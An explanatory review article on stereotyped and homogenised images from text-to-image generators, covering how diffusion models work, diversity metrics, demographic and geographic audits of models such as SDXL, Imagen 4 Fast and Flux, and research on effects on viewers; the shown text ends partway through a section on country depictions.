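# Stereotyped and Homogenised Images from Generative AI, and the Evidence on Diversity in Creative Work

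## How image generators fill in what a prompt leaves out

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are the image generator in OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures paired with text, and the models can then draw scenes that appear nowhere in those collections.

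A prompt of a few words specifies very little of what a finished image contains, and the model supplies the rest. Researchers have found two recurring faults in what it supplies. *Stereotyped output* ties a group, a job or a place to a narrow or skewed set of traits, as when nearly every doctor is a man. *Homogenised output* is a set of images that resemble one another more than the prompt requires, whatever their subject.

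### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are either diffusion or autoregressive models. Diffusion models like Stable Diffusion use three parts to produce a picture: a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

1. The text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that the rest of the system can use.
2. The program fills a grid with random numbers. This is the noise, and it looks like static on an old television. A single number, the seed, determines which random numbers come out.
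3. The denoising network takes in the grid and the encoded prompt and calculates how to change each number in the grid. The program applies a small part of that change and repeats the calculation, so the grid gets slightly less noisy each time.
4. After the last step, the decoder converts the grid into pixels.

In symbols, each pass through step 3 is x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt · v(x_k, t_k; c). Here x_k is the grid after k steps, Δt is the size of a step, t_k measures how far along the process is, c is the encoded prompt and v is the change the network calculates. The four diffusion models tested in *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took between 30 and 50 such steps.

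The direction of v strongly affects variety. According to *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), v points towards the average of the clean images that are consistent with the current noisy image and the prompt. At the first step the grid is pure static, which fits almost any picture of a doctor, so v points towards something like a blurred average doctor. But static is always uneven. One seed may give a darker patch on the left and another a lighter patch at the top, and pictures that fit the patch count for more in the next average. The average narrows with each step until it is a picture of one particular doctor. A new seed starts with different patches, so it should end at a different picture.

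If the network had learned v perfectly, pictures from many seeds would have the same spread as the training pictures for that prompt, and the same skew. Real models produce less variety. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, ran Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 seeds per prompt and averaged the numbers inside the network over the whole picture area, which keeps overall properties and removes local detail. Early on, the result was nearly the same for every seed. This shared component made up 51.2% of the signal's energy. The early steps also settle the layout, so the seed has less effect on the final picture.

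To test the explanation, Kwon and colleagues weakened the common component early in the process. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 and ten pictures per prompt, the Vendi Score, an effective count of the distinct pictures in a set, rose from 1.71 to 2.33, while the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell only from 0.295 to 0.290. The Vendi Score could not reach ten because the pictures share a subject, but the rise is good evidence that the common component was limiting variety. Some of the ways developers tune and run models also reduce variety, including guidance (pushing each picture harder towards the prompt), distillation (compressing many steps into a few) and training on human preferences. The seed's influence also differs between models. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), deliberately chosen seeds gave more varied compositions with Stable Diffusion 2.0 but not with SDXL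 Turbo, which needs very few steps.

An autoregressive model builds a picture out of tokens, small pieces from a fixed visual vocabulary, instead of cleaning up a grid of static. It predicts the tokens one after another from the prompt and the pieces already in place. Emu3.5, one of the two autoregressive models that Conde and colleagues tested, uses 32 rows of 32 tokens for a picture 512 pixels wide. The randomness comes from the program picking each token by lot, according to the probabilities that the model has calculated. If the program always takes the most probable token instead, changing the seed has no effect. The generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 is autoregressive, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), whereas its predecessor, DALL·E 3, is a diffusion model.

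Even with a fixed seed, the same prompt can produce different pictures. Conde and colleagues found that exact reruns gave bit-for-bit identical pictures, but the picture usually changed when the program processed the request in a batch with others or ran on a different type of graphics chip, probably because rounding errors then add up in a different order. Most of the altered pictures were just as good as the originals, but anyone who wants to reproduce an audit's exact pictures needs to know the hardware and the batch as well as the seeds.

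### What the prompt leaves open

Any description of reasonable length omits most of what a viewer would see. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, give the example of "a man counting money in a car". The phrase doesn't specify the man's age, the light or the camera angle. It also leaves out the look of the banknotes, the number plate and the side the steering wheel is on, which all vary by country. A photograph of the scene would still have to show the wheel on one side or the other. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that when a prompt leaves a detail out, a model is likely to fall back on correlations in its training data, and that this is how stereotypes get in.

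A picture can sometimes be as vague as the prompt, for example by showing a stick figure with no skin tone or a person from behind, with the face hidden. Hutchinson and colleagues call this approach "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", but it is little use to someone who wants a portrait. Their alternative, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is to return a set of pictures that covers the possible readings of the prompt, which requires deciding which readings to include.

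Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, use a stricter definition and count any attribute that the prompt did not imply as a hallucination. They give two examples, which they did not measure: "a doctor" that consistently yields a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" that always comes out tall, tiered and white. Taken literally, the definition means that every photographic portrait of a doctor contains a hallucination, since any face has details that the prompt did not imply. The problem in both examples is that the same attributes recur across images, which nobody can check from a single picture.

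Image generators have defaults for objects as well as people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) tested five models on eight kinds of object, including cars, toasters and teddy bears, and compared images from plain prompts with images from prompts that named a demographic group. The plain-prompt images were most similar to those for middle-aged people (a difference score of 0.222) and white people (0.234), and least similar to those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). The gaps are modest, but objects such as toasters have no age or sex, so any such pattern comes from the model.

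In the extreme case, a prompt contains terms that the model has not learned. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) studied such prompts in Midjourney. The model always returned an image, and many unrelated prompts produced closely similar ones, which they call default images. An analysis of more than 750,000 images showed the same pattern.

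Newer products can fill in some of the missing details before they start generating the image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that applies the company's reasoning models to a basic prompt in producing the final image. The tendencies of a language model may then shape the image along with those of the image generator.

### Two faulty sets of doctors

Suppose a model draws ten pictures for the prompt "a doctor", and nine show men. The men may differ in every other respect, such as age, clothing and setting, but the proportion of men in the set is still too high.

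Now suppose a second model draws five male and five female doctors. All five women are about thirty and slim, with the same long brown hair and the same smile, while the men vary as much as before. A count of men and women would miss the lack of variety among the women. Stereotyping and homogenisation can overlap here. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) treat low variety within a group as a possible sign of stereotyped portrayal in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, and a model that draws only one kind of female doctor seems to fit that description.

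Totals over many prompts can hide a lack of variety within each prompt. A model that drew only men for half of all jobs and only women for the other half would still show a 50:50 split overall. Google's report on its own model, *Imagen 3* (2024), therefore gives two figures. Between Imagen 2 and Imagen 3, the overall share of masculine-looking people fell only from 67.3% to 62.5%, while the share of prompts whose pictures were all in one gender category dropped from 50% to about 15%.

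Ten pictures are also too few to judge a model on. A model that draws men 70% of the time would produce nine or more men in about 15% of sets of ten. The professions test in *Imagen 3* used 100 pictures for each of 140 jobs, and Mucher and colleagues generated 100 for each of 150 prompts.

### Putting a number on likeness

Researchers can find a group's share of a set of images by counting. To detect that five women in those images look nearly identical, they need a measure of how similar two pictures are, and the usual one starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a picture or a text, produced by a neural network trained to give similar items lists that are close together.

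Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let picture A have the embedding (3, 4), picture B (4, 3) and picture C (4, −3). Cosine similarity multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

- A and B: (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- B and C: (4×4 + 3×(−3)) / (5×5) = 7/25 = 0.28
- A and C: (3×4 + 4×(−3)) / (5×5) = 0

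A score of 1 means that two embeddings point the same way, so A and B are nearly alike, while A and C have little in common. To score a whole set, researchers average over all the pairs, which gives 0.41 here. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) instead uses distance, which is one minus the similarity, averaged over every pair of pictures made from different seeds. The average distance for this set is 0.59, and a higher figure means more variety.

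The five women in the second set of doctors make ten pairs, and so do the five men. If the women's pairs had an average similarity of 0.9 and the men's 0.5, the scores would make the fault that the count missed clear. As a real example, Mucher and colleagues report a similarity of 0.838 between two faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, one for "a person from Oakland" and one for "a person from Queens".

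A similarity score of this kind depends on which network produces the embeddings. Mucher and colleagues used CLIP embeddings, which capture a picture's overall look, style and composition, and a second set that captures only the shape of the face. If five pictures show the same woman in five different hospitals, their CLIP similarity may be fairly low while their face similarity stays close to 1. The score also depends on the prompt. The researchers' prompts all asked for an ID-style portrait on a clean background, which raises CLIP similarity for every group, so comparing groups is more informative than the raw scores.

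### Three places where sameness can appear

Most of the examples so far involve running one prompt repeatedly. A model's *within-prompt diversity* is how much the resulting pictures differ, and a researcher can measure it without involving users.

Images can also be similar across the work of many people who use the same tool. *Collective diversity* is how much the work differs from person to person, and it can be high or low regardless of how much variety a model gives for a single prompt. A model with little variety per prompt may still serve a varied community if its users write very different prompts. Or a hundred illustrators may each get four quite different options and all pick the one with the dramatic sunset, so their finished pictures look alike. Because collective diversity depends on what people ask for and what they keep, research on it has to include people using the tool.

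The third place is a chain, in which each picture starts from an earlier one. A user edits a result, someone else remixes it, or a developer trains a new model on generated pictures. Small losses can compound. If each round kept 95% of the previous round's variety, 36% would remain after twenty rounds. But people can also add something new at each round, so a model's behaviour in a single run is not enough to predict whether a chain will lose variety.

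### Diverse compared with what?

Judging whether a set of pictures lacks diversity requires a comparison, and researchers have used at least four. Their findings about jobs, countries and everyday objects all depend on which one they chose.

One standard for judging generated images is the make-up of a real population, as recorded in a census, but the choice of population can reverse the result. Mucher and colleagues compared three generators with US Census figures and found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from them. They also point out that Asian people make up a much larger share of the world population than of the US population, and that the model's output was closer to the world figure for this group. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses the world population as its standard, under which about 11% of faces should be white. For three of the eight models in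 that study, the share was more than 80%.

Equal shares are another option, and the two targets can differ widely. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that lets the user choose the target. In their illustration for "a doctor", a language model supplies shares of 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. If a generator's 100 pictures of doctors split 60, 20, 6 and 14 across these groups, about five would have to change to match the language model's shares, and 35 to reach four equal quarters. The equal target also depends on how many categories are used.

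Only about 5% of US lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues ask whether an image generator should reproduce that share or show a more equal future. Neither option is neutral, because accurate shares can reinforce an existing exclusion, while equal shares give a false impression of who holds the job now.

Image sets can also be judged by whether they cover the range that exists in the world, whatever the proportions. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) define a perfectly diverse set as one in which every possible value of every relevant attribute appears at least once. The first set of doctors meets this standard for sex, since one woman is enough. OpenAI reported figures of both kinds for its March 2025 generator, using 20 pictures per prompt. Of the prompts about individuals, 85% produced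 more than one race, but the same pictures scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 means a single race throughout and 1 means equal shares. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its September 2026 successor, *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, contain no such figures.

The last comparison is with what the user wants, which is sometimes no variation. OpenAI, for example, treats "the founding fathers" as a prompt where the demographic details should stay the same in every picture. For open prompts, *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, 2023) presents a tool that displays the mix of gender, race and age in a model's output and lets people adjust it to their own view of the world. In a study with 18 users, the tool helped them represent their varied viewpoints in the pictures. A user's view can also be a stereotype, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that their own system doesn't stop someone from choosing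 a biased target, though it records the choice so that others can dispute it.

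## Who appears when the prompt names a job, a surname or a race

To audit an image generator, researchers write prompts that leave out a person's race or gender, generate many pictures for each prompt, label the people in them and compare each group's share with some standard. Three early audits date from 2023. Bianchi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* and found that it tended to draw attractive people as white, thugs as Black and terrorists as brown men with beards. Luccioni and colleagues used 146 prompts in *Stable Bias* and found slightly more gender bias and less visual variety in Stable Diffusion 2.0 than in version 1.5. For the Bloomberg article *Generative AI Takes Stereotypes and Bias From Bad to Worse*, Nicoletti and Bass ran 14 prompts 300 times each, had people rate the skin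 tones and concluded that generative AI makes stereotypes and bias worse.

### An audit against the US census

Mucher and colleagues at the University of Virginia wanted results for each prompt instead of averages over many. Their prompts asked for a person with one of 50 jobs, from one of 50 places or with one of 50 surnames. They generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of three models, Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell, for a total of 45,000 pictures. All three are quick, cheap versions, and the companies' best models may behave differently.

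Jobs, places and surnames correlate with race in the United States. American courts and regulators accept such proxies as indirect evidence of discrimination, for example when a lender refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods. The Census Bureau publishes racial figures for all three, so the images for each prompt can be compared with the real racial mix. For each racial group, the researchers picked jobs, places and surnames in which that group is especially common, which makes the test hard for a model that draws the same mix of people every time.

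Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, labelled each person as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. To compare the labels with the census, the researchers used the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is group x's share of the pictures and Q(x) is its share in the census. Suppose people with a given surname are 60% white, 30% Black and 10% Asian, while a model's pictures of them are 90% white, 5% Black and 5% Asian. The distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30, so 30 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the census. With 100 pictures, even a generator that drew people at random from a population with the census shares would score around 0.05 by chance.

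| Average distance from the census | All prompts | Jobs | Places | Surnames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.523 |

All three models drew too few Black people by this standard. Imagen 4 Fast drew the fewest. Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 pictures as Black, and Imagen fell short of the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%. The gap was widest for places and surnames with a Black share of more than 40%. Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell drew too many white people, while Stable Diffusion drew too few. Stable Diffusion also drew too many Asian CEOs and actors but too few Asian nail technicians.

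Surnames that clearly indicate a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave distances below 0.1 in all three models. Surnames common among Black Americans, such as Charles, produced too few images of Black people, probably because "Charles" carries little information about a person's origins, so the model falls back on its default.

Mucher and colleagues also measured skin tone. A neural network marked the skin in each picture, and a program averaged its colour and recorded the lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). For people labelled Black, the average was 31.5 in Stable Diffusion, 48.0 in Flux Schnell and 50.1 in Imagen 4 Fast. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but had the most varied skin tones, while Imagen 4 Fast had the lightest and most uniform ones. Flux Schnell gave Black people lighter skin in pictures for jobs than in those for places and surnames.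 The researchers found no statistically significant link between lighter skin and better-paid jobs.

The third measure, the *homogeneity gap*, is the average cosine similarity among pictures of one group minus their average similarity to pictures of other groups. Suppose pictures A and B show one group and picture C shows another. If the similarity is 0.96 between A and B, 0 between A and C, and 0.28 between B and C, then the average within the group is 0.96, the average across groups is 0.14, and the gap is 0.82. Real gaps are much smaller. Pictures of a group with a large gap look more alike than the model's pictures do in general.

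Pictures of Black people had the highest within-group similarity in all three models. Flux Schnell drew the most varied faces overall, but its gap for Black faces was still 0.110. For Asian people, the gap was larger when the embeddings captured the whole picture (0.088 in Stable Diffusion and 0.106 in Imagen 4 Fast) than when they captured only the face (0.065 and 0.083). Styling therefore accounted for more of the likeness than facial features did. White faces could also look alike, with a gap of 0.107 in Stable Diffusion. That model's pictures were the most alike overall, despite their wide range of skin tones.

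For the surname Kim, all three models drew groups in proportions close to the census, but the people Imagen 4 Fast drew looked much the same. Its homogeneity gap for the name was 0.237, one of the model's largest.

Some of the results on likeness are weak because they rest on very few pictures. Imagen 4 Fast's darkest faces had an average similarity of 0.405, against 0.183 for the next band of skin tones, but there were only 40 of them. The face network may also inflate the scores for some groups. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) cites US government tests of face recognition in which false-match rates differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. A network that often confuses real people from one group would also give generated faces from that group a high similarity score, even if they varied widely.

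### Likeness within a race

Mucher and colleagues took the idea of measuring likeness within a race from *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025). That study examined Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an older and widely used version of Stable Diffusion. In 320,000 portraits covering 32 jobs, women made up 4.9% of doctors and 99.3% of nurses. Black people made up 87.5% of security guards and 53.5% of cleaners, while 90.7% of television presenters were white. The researchers also put character traits and social labels into the prompt. None of the 10,000 pictures of a terrorist showed a white person, and most pictures for "poor" and "criminal" showed Black people.

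AlDahoul and colleagues measured how alike generated faces of the same race were. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of six races, used a face-recognition network to compute an embedding for every face, and calculated each picture's average cosine similarity to all the others of the same race. The pictures of White people were the least alike, and those of Middle Eastern people were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61.

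The researchers first noticed the likeness by eye. In a small random sample, all the Middle Eastern men had beards and brown skin, and the women had almost identical skin tones and seemed to be wearing traditional dress. The paper's summary extends this to nearly all of SDXL's Middle Eastern men. The similarity scores cover a large set of images and support the general claim of likeness, but they can't show that beards or clothes are the reason for it.

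AlDahoul and colleagues built separate remedies for the skewed shares and for the likeness. For the shares, they had SDXL generate pictures of 21 jobs for each of the 12 combinations of race and gender, then trained an add-on to the model on each set. For every request, the program picks one add-on at random, with probabilities the user sets. When each add-on was equally likely, women made up between 48.6% and 52.2% of the pictures for every job, including jobs left out of the training. Having GPT-4 add a random race and gender to the prompt worked about as well.

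The racial balance was less exact. Each of the six races should have made up 16.7% of the doctors, but the researchers' classifier counted 27.7% as Middle Eastern and only 5.7% as Latino. Together these two groups make up about a third of the doctors, which is the share they should have. It seems that the model drew many of the Latino doctors with features that the classifier labels as Middle Eastern, or that the classifier confuses the two groups.

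To make the faces less alike, the researchers trained SDXL further on photographs of real people from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection. The average similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern people and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino people. This partly answers the worry about face networks, because the same network scored the pictures before and after the training and so can detect variety among Middle Eastern faces. Some of the drop may come from the more varied poses and lighting of ordinary photographs.

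### Skin tone in successive versions

A study that measures only skin colour does not need racial labels. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan used a list from psychology of 93 stigmatised identities, including psoriasis, homelessness, a criminal record and seven racial and ethnic groups. They generated 50 pictures for each identity with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, plus 50 of "a person".

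Skin tones in SDXL varied about 30% less than in the earlier versions. The standard deviation of lightness fell from 10.9 in version 1.5 to 8.2 in SDXL, and the standard deviation of hue, which runs from reddish to yellowish, fell from 13.5 to 7.3. In three collections of photographs of real faces, the standard deviation of lightness was between 10.1 and 12.0. However, in its developers' own tests, users preferred SDXL's pictures in 36.9% of cases, against 6.7% for version 2.1.

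Wilson and colleagues also measured how different skin tones look to the human eye, on a scale where tones less than 5 apart are hard to distinguish. For the stigmatised identities, the average distance from a prompt's typical skin tone fell from 8.2 in version 1.5 to 4.6 in SDXL. The figure for the unmarked "a person" also fell, from 8.0 to 4.8, so SDXL seems to have lost variety overall. The researchers stress that most stigmatised identities varied less than "a person", but the difference is small and the figure for "a person" rests on a single prompt.

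SDXL drew almost everyone with darker skin than version 1.5 did. Average lightness fell from 66.8 to 58.3 for "a person" and from 66.6 to 57.4 for the stigmatised identities. This could count as progress, since earlier versions tended to draw light skin, but a general darkening can't explain the much larger drops for racial and ethnic groups (from 62.2 to 48.9) and for "working class or poor" (from 61.2 to 38.1). SDXL also drew multiracial people with dark skin, although most multiracial Americans count white among their races.

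### Gender outside the workplace

Most audits of gender have looked at jobs. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covered 575 jobs, but also 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places and 500 objects. The activities came from American crowdworkers' descriptions of what they had been doing recently. For each prompt, the researchers generated 200 pictures with each of five models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion families, over 3.2 million in all. They kept the 2.3 million in which everyone with a recognisable gender had the same one, and calculated the share that showed women.

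Women appeared in 88% of the pictures for baby care, 85% for crafts and 83% for shopping, but in 3% for mowing the lawn, 8% for car maintenance and 9% for computer games. Housework showed a similar split, with women in 68% of the pictures for laundry and 5% for outdoor work on the house. For activities related to making money, the figure was 24%. Jobs were the most divided category, ranging from 96% women for nursing to 1% for construction, and objects were the least divided, with most near 40%. The five models were very similar in which prompts produced more women and which produced more men.

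Girrbach and colleagues had US workforce figures for 365 of the jobs. In jobs where most workers are men, the pictures showed a higher share of men than the workforce in 79% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In jobs where most workers are women, the pictures showed a higher share of women than the workforce in only 41% to 63% of cases. If the models only exaggerated existing majorities, the two ranges would be similar. The models appear to skew towards men in general, in addition to reproducing stereotypes.

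Later versions of Stable Diffusion still underrepresent women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four generations of the model, from 1.5 to 3 Medium, on 20 jobs. On average, women's share of the images was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce in those jobs. Women are 48% of American scientists, but men appeared in 82% to 99% of the pictures of scientists.

Not all image models favour men, however. In early 2026, Balestrio generated 3,200 photorealistic pictures from four neutral prompts with two commercial models. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time, whereas Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced women 93.7% of the time. The OpenAI model's results also varied greatly with the wording, as "a human being" gave 99.2% men and "someone" gave 72.5% women. An audit that used only one of these phrases would have reported a strong default, possibly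 in the wrong direction.

### How far to trust the labels

Nearly all these figures depend on a second AI model that labels the apparent race or gender of each generated person. Gender is easier to label than race. The model that Girrbach and colleagues used agreed with human gender labels on 228 of 229 test photographs.

Race is harder to label, partly because an invented person has no true race to check against. Mucher and colleagues had two members of their team label 300 pictures, then compared their labels with each other and with Gemini's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. A similar measure of agreement among all three raters was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category.

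When Gemini made a mistake, it tended to label someone as Hispanic whom the two researchers saw as white. The count of white people is therefore probably too low, which strengthens the finding that Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell draw too many white people. The audit also found that Imagen 4 Fast draws too many Hispanic people for place names, but Gemini's mistakes make that result much less secure.

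The classifier that AlDahoul and colleagues built identified race correctly in 78% of real photographs and 88% of SDXL's pictures, where the correct answer was the race in the prompt. Stereotyping may itself make the classifier look more accurate on SDXL's pictures, because stereotyped images of people are easier to classify by race.

People also sometimes disagree about the race and gender of generated faces. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 30 observers classified 100 images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.611. By majority vote, 85 of the images showed white men. A few disputed faces would hardly affect that result, but they could easily account for a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

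The usual measures of bias may not fully capture what people mean by it. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected people's own ratings of job pictures from five models and found that the established metrics only partly matched them.

### Do models exaggerate their training data?

Even with perfect labels, whether a model seems biased depends on what its images are compared with. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked SDXL for "a photo of a person", 47% of the people were white. White people were therefore heavily overrepresented compared with the world population, but underrepresented compared with the data on which Stable Diffusion was trained, a collection of web pictures called LAION-5B. In a sample of faces from that collection, the researchers found that 63% were white.

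A comparison with the training data should at least show what the model itself contributes. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that this comparison can easily mislead. They studied 62 jobs in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and defined amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures for a job and T is the percentage in the training pictures whose captions mention it. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. Across all jobs and prompts the average was 12.57, which looks like substantial exaggeration.

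But an auditor's prompt leaves out the person's gender, while 59.5% of the captions in the training data stated it. Captions mentioned gender more often when that gender was unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics did so, against 30% for male mechanics. The fair comparison is therefore with captions that also leave gender out. Among engineers with such captions, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

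Seshadri and colleagues then made captions and prompts more alike, step by step:

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |

Using the captions themselves as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68. This overstates the improvement, because many of the captions specified which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05.

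So most of the apparent exaggeration came from the comparison, not the model. But the study doesn't rule out bias from the model, because Seshadri and colleagues left out jobs in which the majority switched, for example from mostly women in the training data to mostly men in the generated pictures. A general pull towards men, like the one Girrbach and colleagues found, would show up in exactly those jobs. The study also covers only gender, and only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

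The same problem affects a claim by AlDahoul and colleagues. They concluded that the training data could not fully explain SDXL's bias, because men and women were equally common in their sample of training faces but 65% of the people SDXL generated were men. However, they had selected the training pictures by looking for captions with words such as "man" and "woman", and their prompt contained neither word.

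Someone who asks for an engineer gets an image of a woman about one time in ten, whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects the remedy. If the mismatch between captions and prompts is to blame, developers could rewrite the training captions to resemble what people type, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

### Effects on viewers

AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether skewed pictures influence the people who see them. In four preregistered experiments, US residents looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each person and then estimated a percentage. In the first experiment, the pictures showed people in one job, such as chefs. Some participants saw six white people and others saw one person from each of six races, and both groups estimated what percentage of US chefs are white. The second experiment did the same for the share of men in a job. In the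 third and fourth, participants estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards and what percentage of Middle Eastern women cover their heads. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

The varied pictures led to lower estimates than no pictures in all four experiments. The uniform pictures led to higher estimates in three, but in the fourth they had no significant effect on the estimated share of white people in a job. Half of the participants read that an artist had made the pictures and half read that an AI had, but this made no significant difference.

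The researchers describe these shifts as decreases and increases in bias. The data don't establish that, since a lower estimate of how many Middle Eastern men have beards isn't necessarily more accurate. Participants had also just described the relevant feature of each person, such as race or facial hair, which drew their attention to it. The experiments are good evidence that six pictures can change an estimate made moments later, but they didn't test whether the effect lasts or changes how people treat others.

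Stereotypes can also spread through the pictures people choose to use. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments on such choices, with 2,994 US adults. Participants made fewer biased choices when less of the AI-generated content was stereotyped. Awareness of the problem was not enough to stop them from choosing harmless stereotypes.

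## How image generators picture different countries

The name of a country in a prompt affects the people in the picture, and it can also change the walls of a house, the surface of the road and the kind of stove in the kitchen. The audits of race and skin tone did not cover these details, and early tests of how models draw countries relied on viewers noticing what looked wrong.

### Barbie in 194 countries

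In July 2023, BuzzFeed published images made with Midjourney of how Barbie might look in 194 countries. BuzzFeed included a disclaimer that the images revealed biases and stereotypes in AI models. According to Business Insider, readers still objected that the German Barbie's outfit resembled a Nazi uniform and that the South Sudanese Barbie had a gun. Middle East Eye reported that the Lebanese Barbie stood among debris and that the Barbies from Qatar and Kuwait wore traditional men's clothing.

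That October, the news site Rest of World published a larger test of Midjourney, with 100 pictures for each combination of prompt and country, 3,000 in all. The prompt "an Indian person" almost always produced an old man with a beard, and pictures of Indonesian food nearly always showed it on banana leaves, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

These tests all used Midjourney. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* compared it with Kandinsky, from Russia's Sber AI, and Adobe Firefly, whose developer had promised to counter harmful bias. Midjourney did worst. Its presidential candidates were all white American men, even though the prompt named no country. Firefly varied skin tone and gender more, and adapted the flags to the user's country. But when the prompt described a Ghanaian doctor talking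 with a child in an Oslo hospital, none of the three generators produced a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child. The ranking is only rough, because it is based on four prompts and 16 pictures per generator.

### What GeoDiv asks of a picture

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assessed images with a fixed list of questions instead of a viewer's impression. Prompts such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria" covered ten subjects: backyards, bags, cars, chairs, cooking pots, dogs, houses, plates of food, shopfronts and stoves. The 16 countries were the US, Mexico, Colombia, the UK, Italy, Spain, Turkey, Egypt, Nigeria, the UAE, India, China, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines. Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 Medium and 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev each generated 250 images for every pairing of subject and country, 160,000 in total.

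GeoDiv scores four aspects of each set of pictures:

- **Object:** what the thing itself looks like, such as the shape of a roof.
- **Background:** the surroundings, such as the type of road.
- **Wealth:** a rating of the whole scene from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury).
- **Condition:** a rating of the object from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent).

Scores for wealth and condition can differ. An intact clay pot on muddy ground in Nigeria scored 1 for wealth and 4 for condition, while a dusty sports car in Egypt scored 5 for wealth and 2 for condition.

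Five language models proposed the questions about each object, and a sixth merged them into one list. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Mucher and colleagues used to label race, then wrote the possible answers and examined every picture. It checked whether the feature was visible, then picked either one or more answers or "none of the above", which it chose in only 2.6% of cases.

To turn the answers into a score for variety, Basu and colleagues used the formula

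Score = (e^H − 1) / (n − 1), with H = −Σ p ln p

Here n is the number of possible answers, p is the share of pictures that got a particular answer, and e^H is the effective number of answers. e^H works like the Vendi Score but counts answers instead of comparing embeddings. If every picture gets the same answer, e^H is 1 and the score is 0. If all the answers are equally common, e^H equals n and the score is 1. For wealth and condition, the answers are the five ratings, and the researchers also report the average rating.

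### A house in Egypt and a house in the UK

One of GeoDiv's 12 questions about a house is what its outside walls are mainly made of. The possible answers are concrete, stone, metal, wood, glass and brick. In the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British houses were brick.

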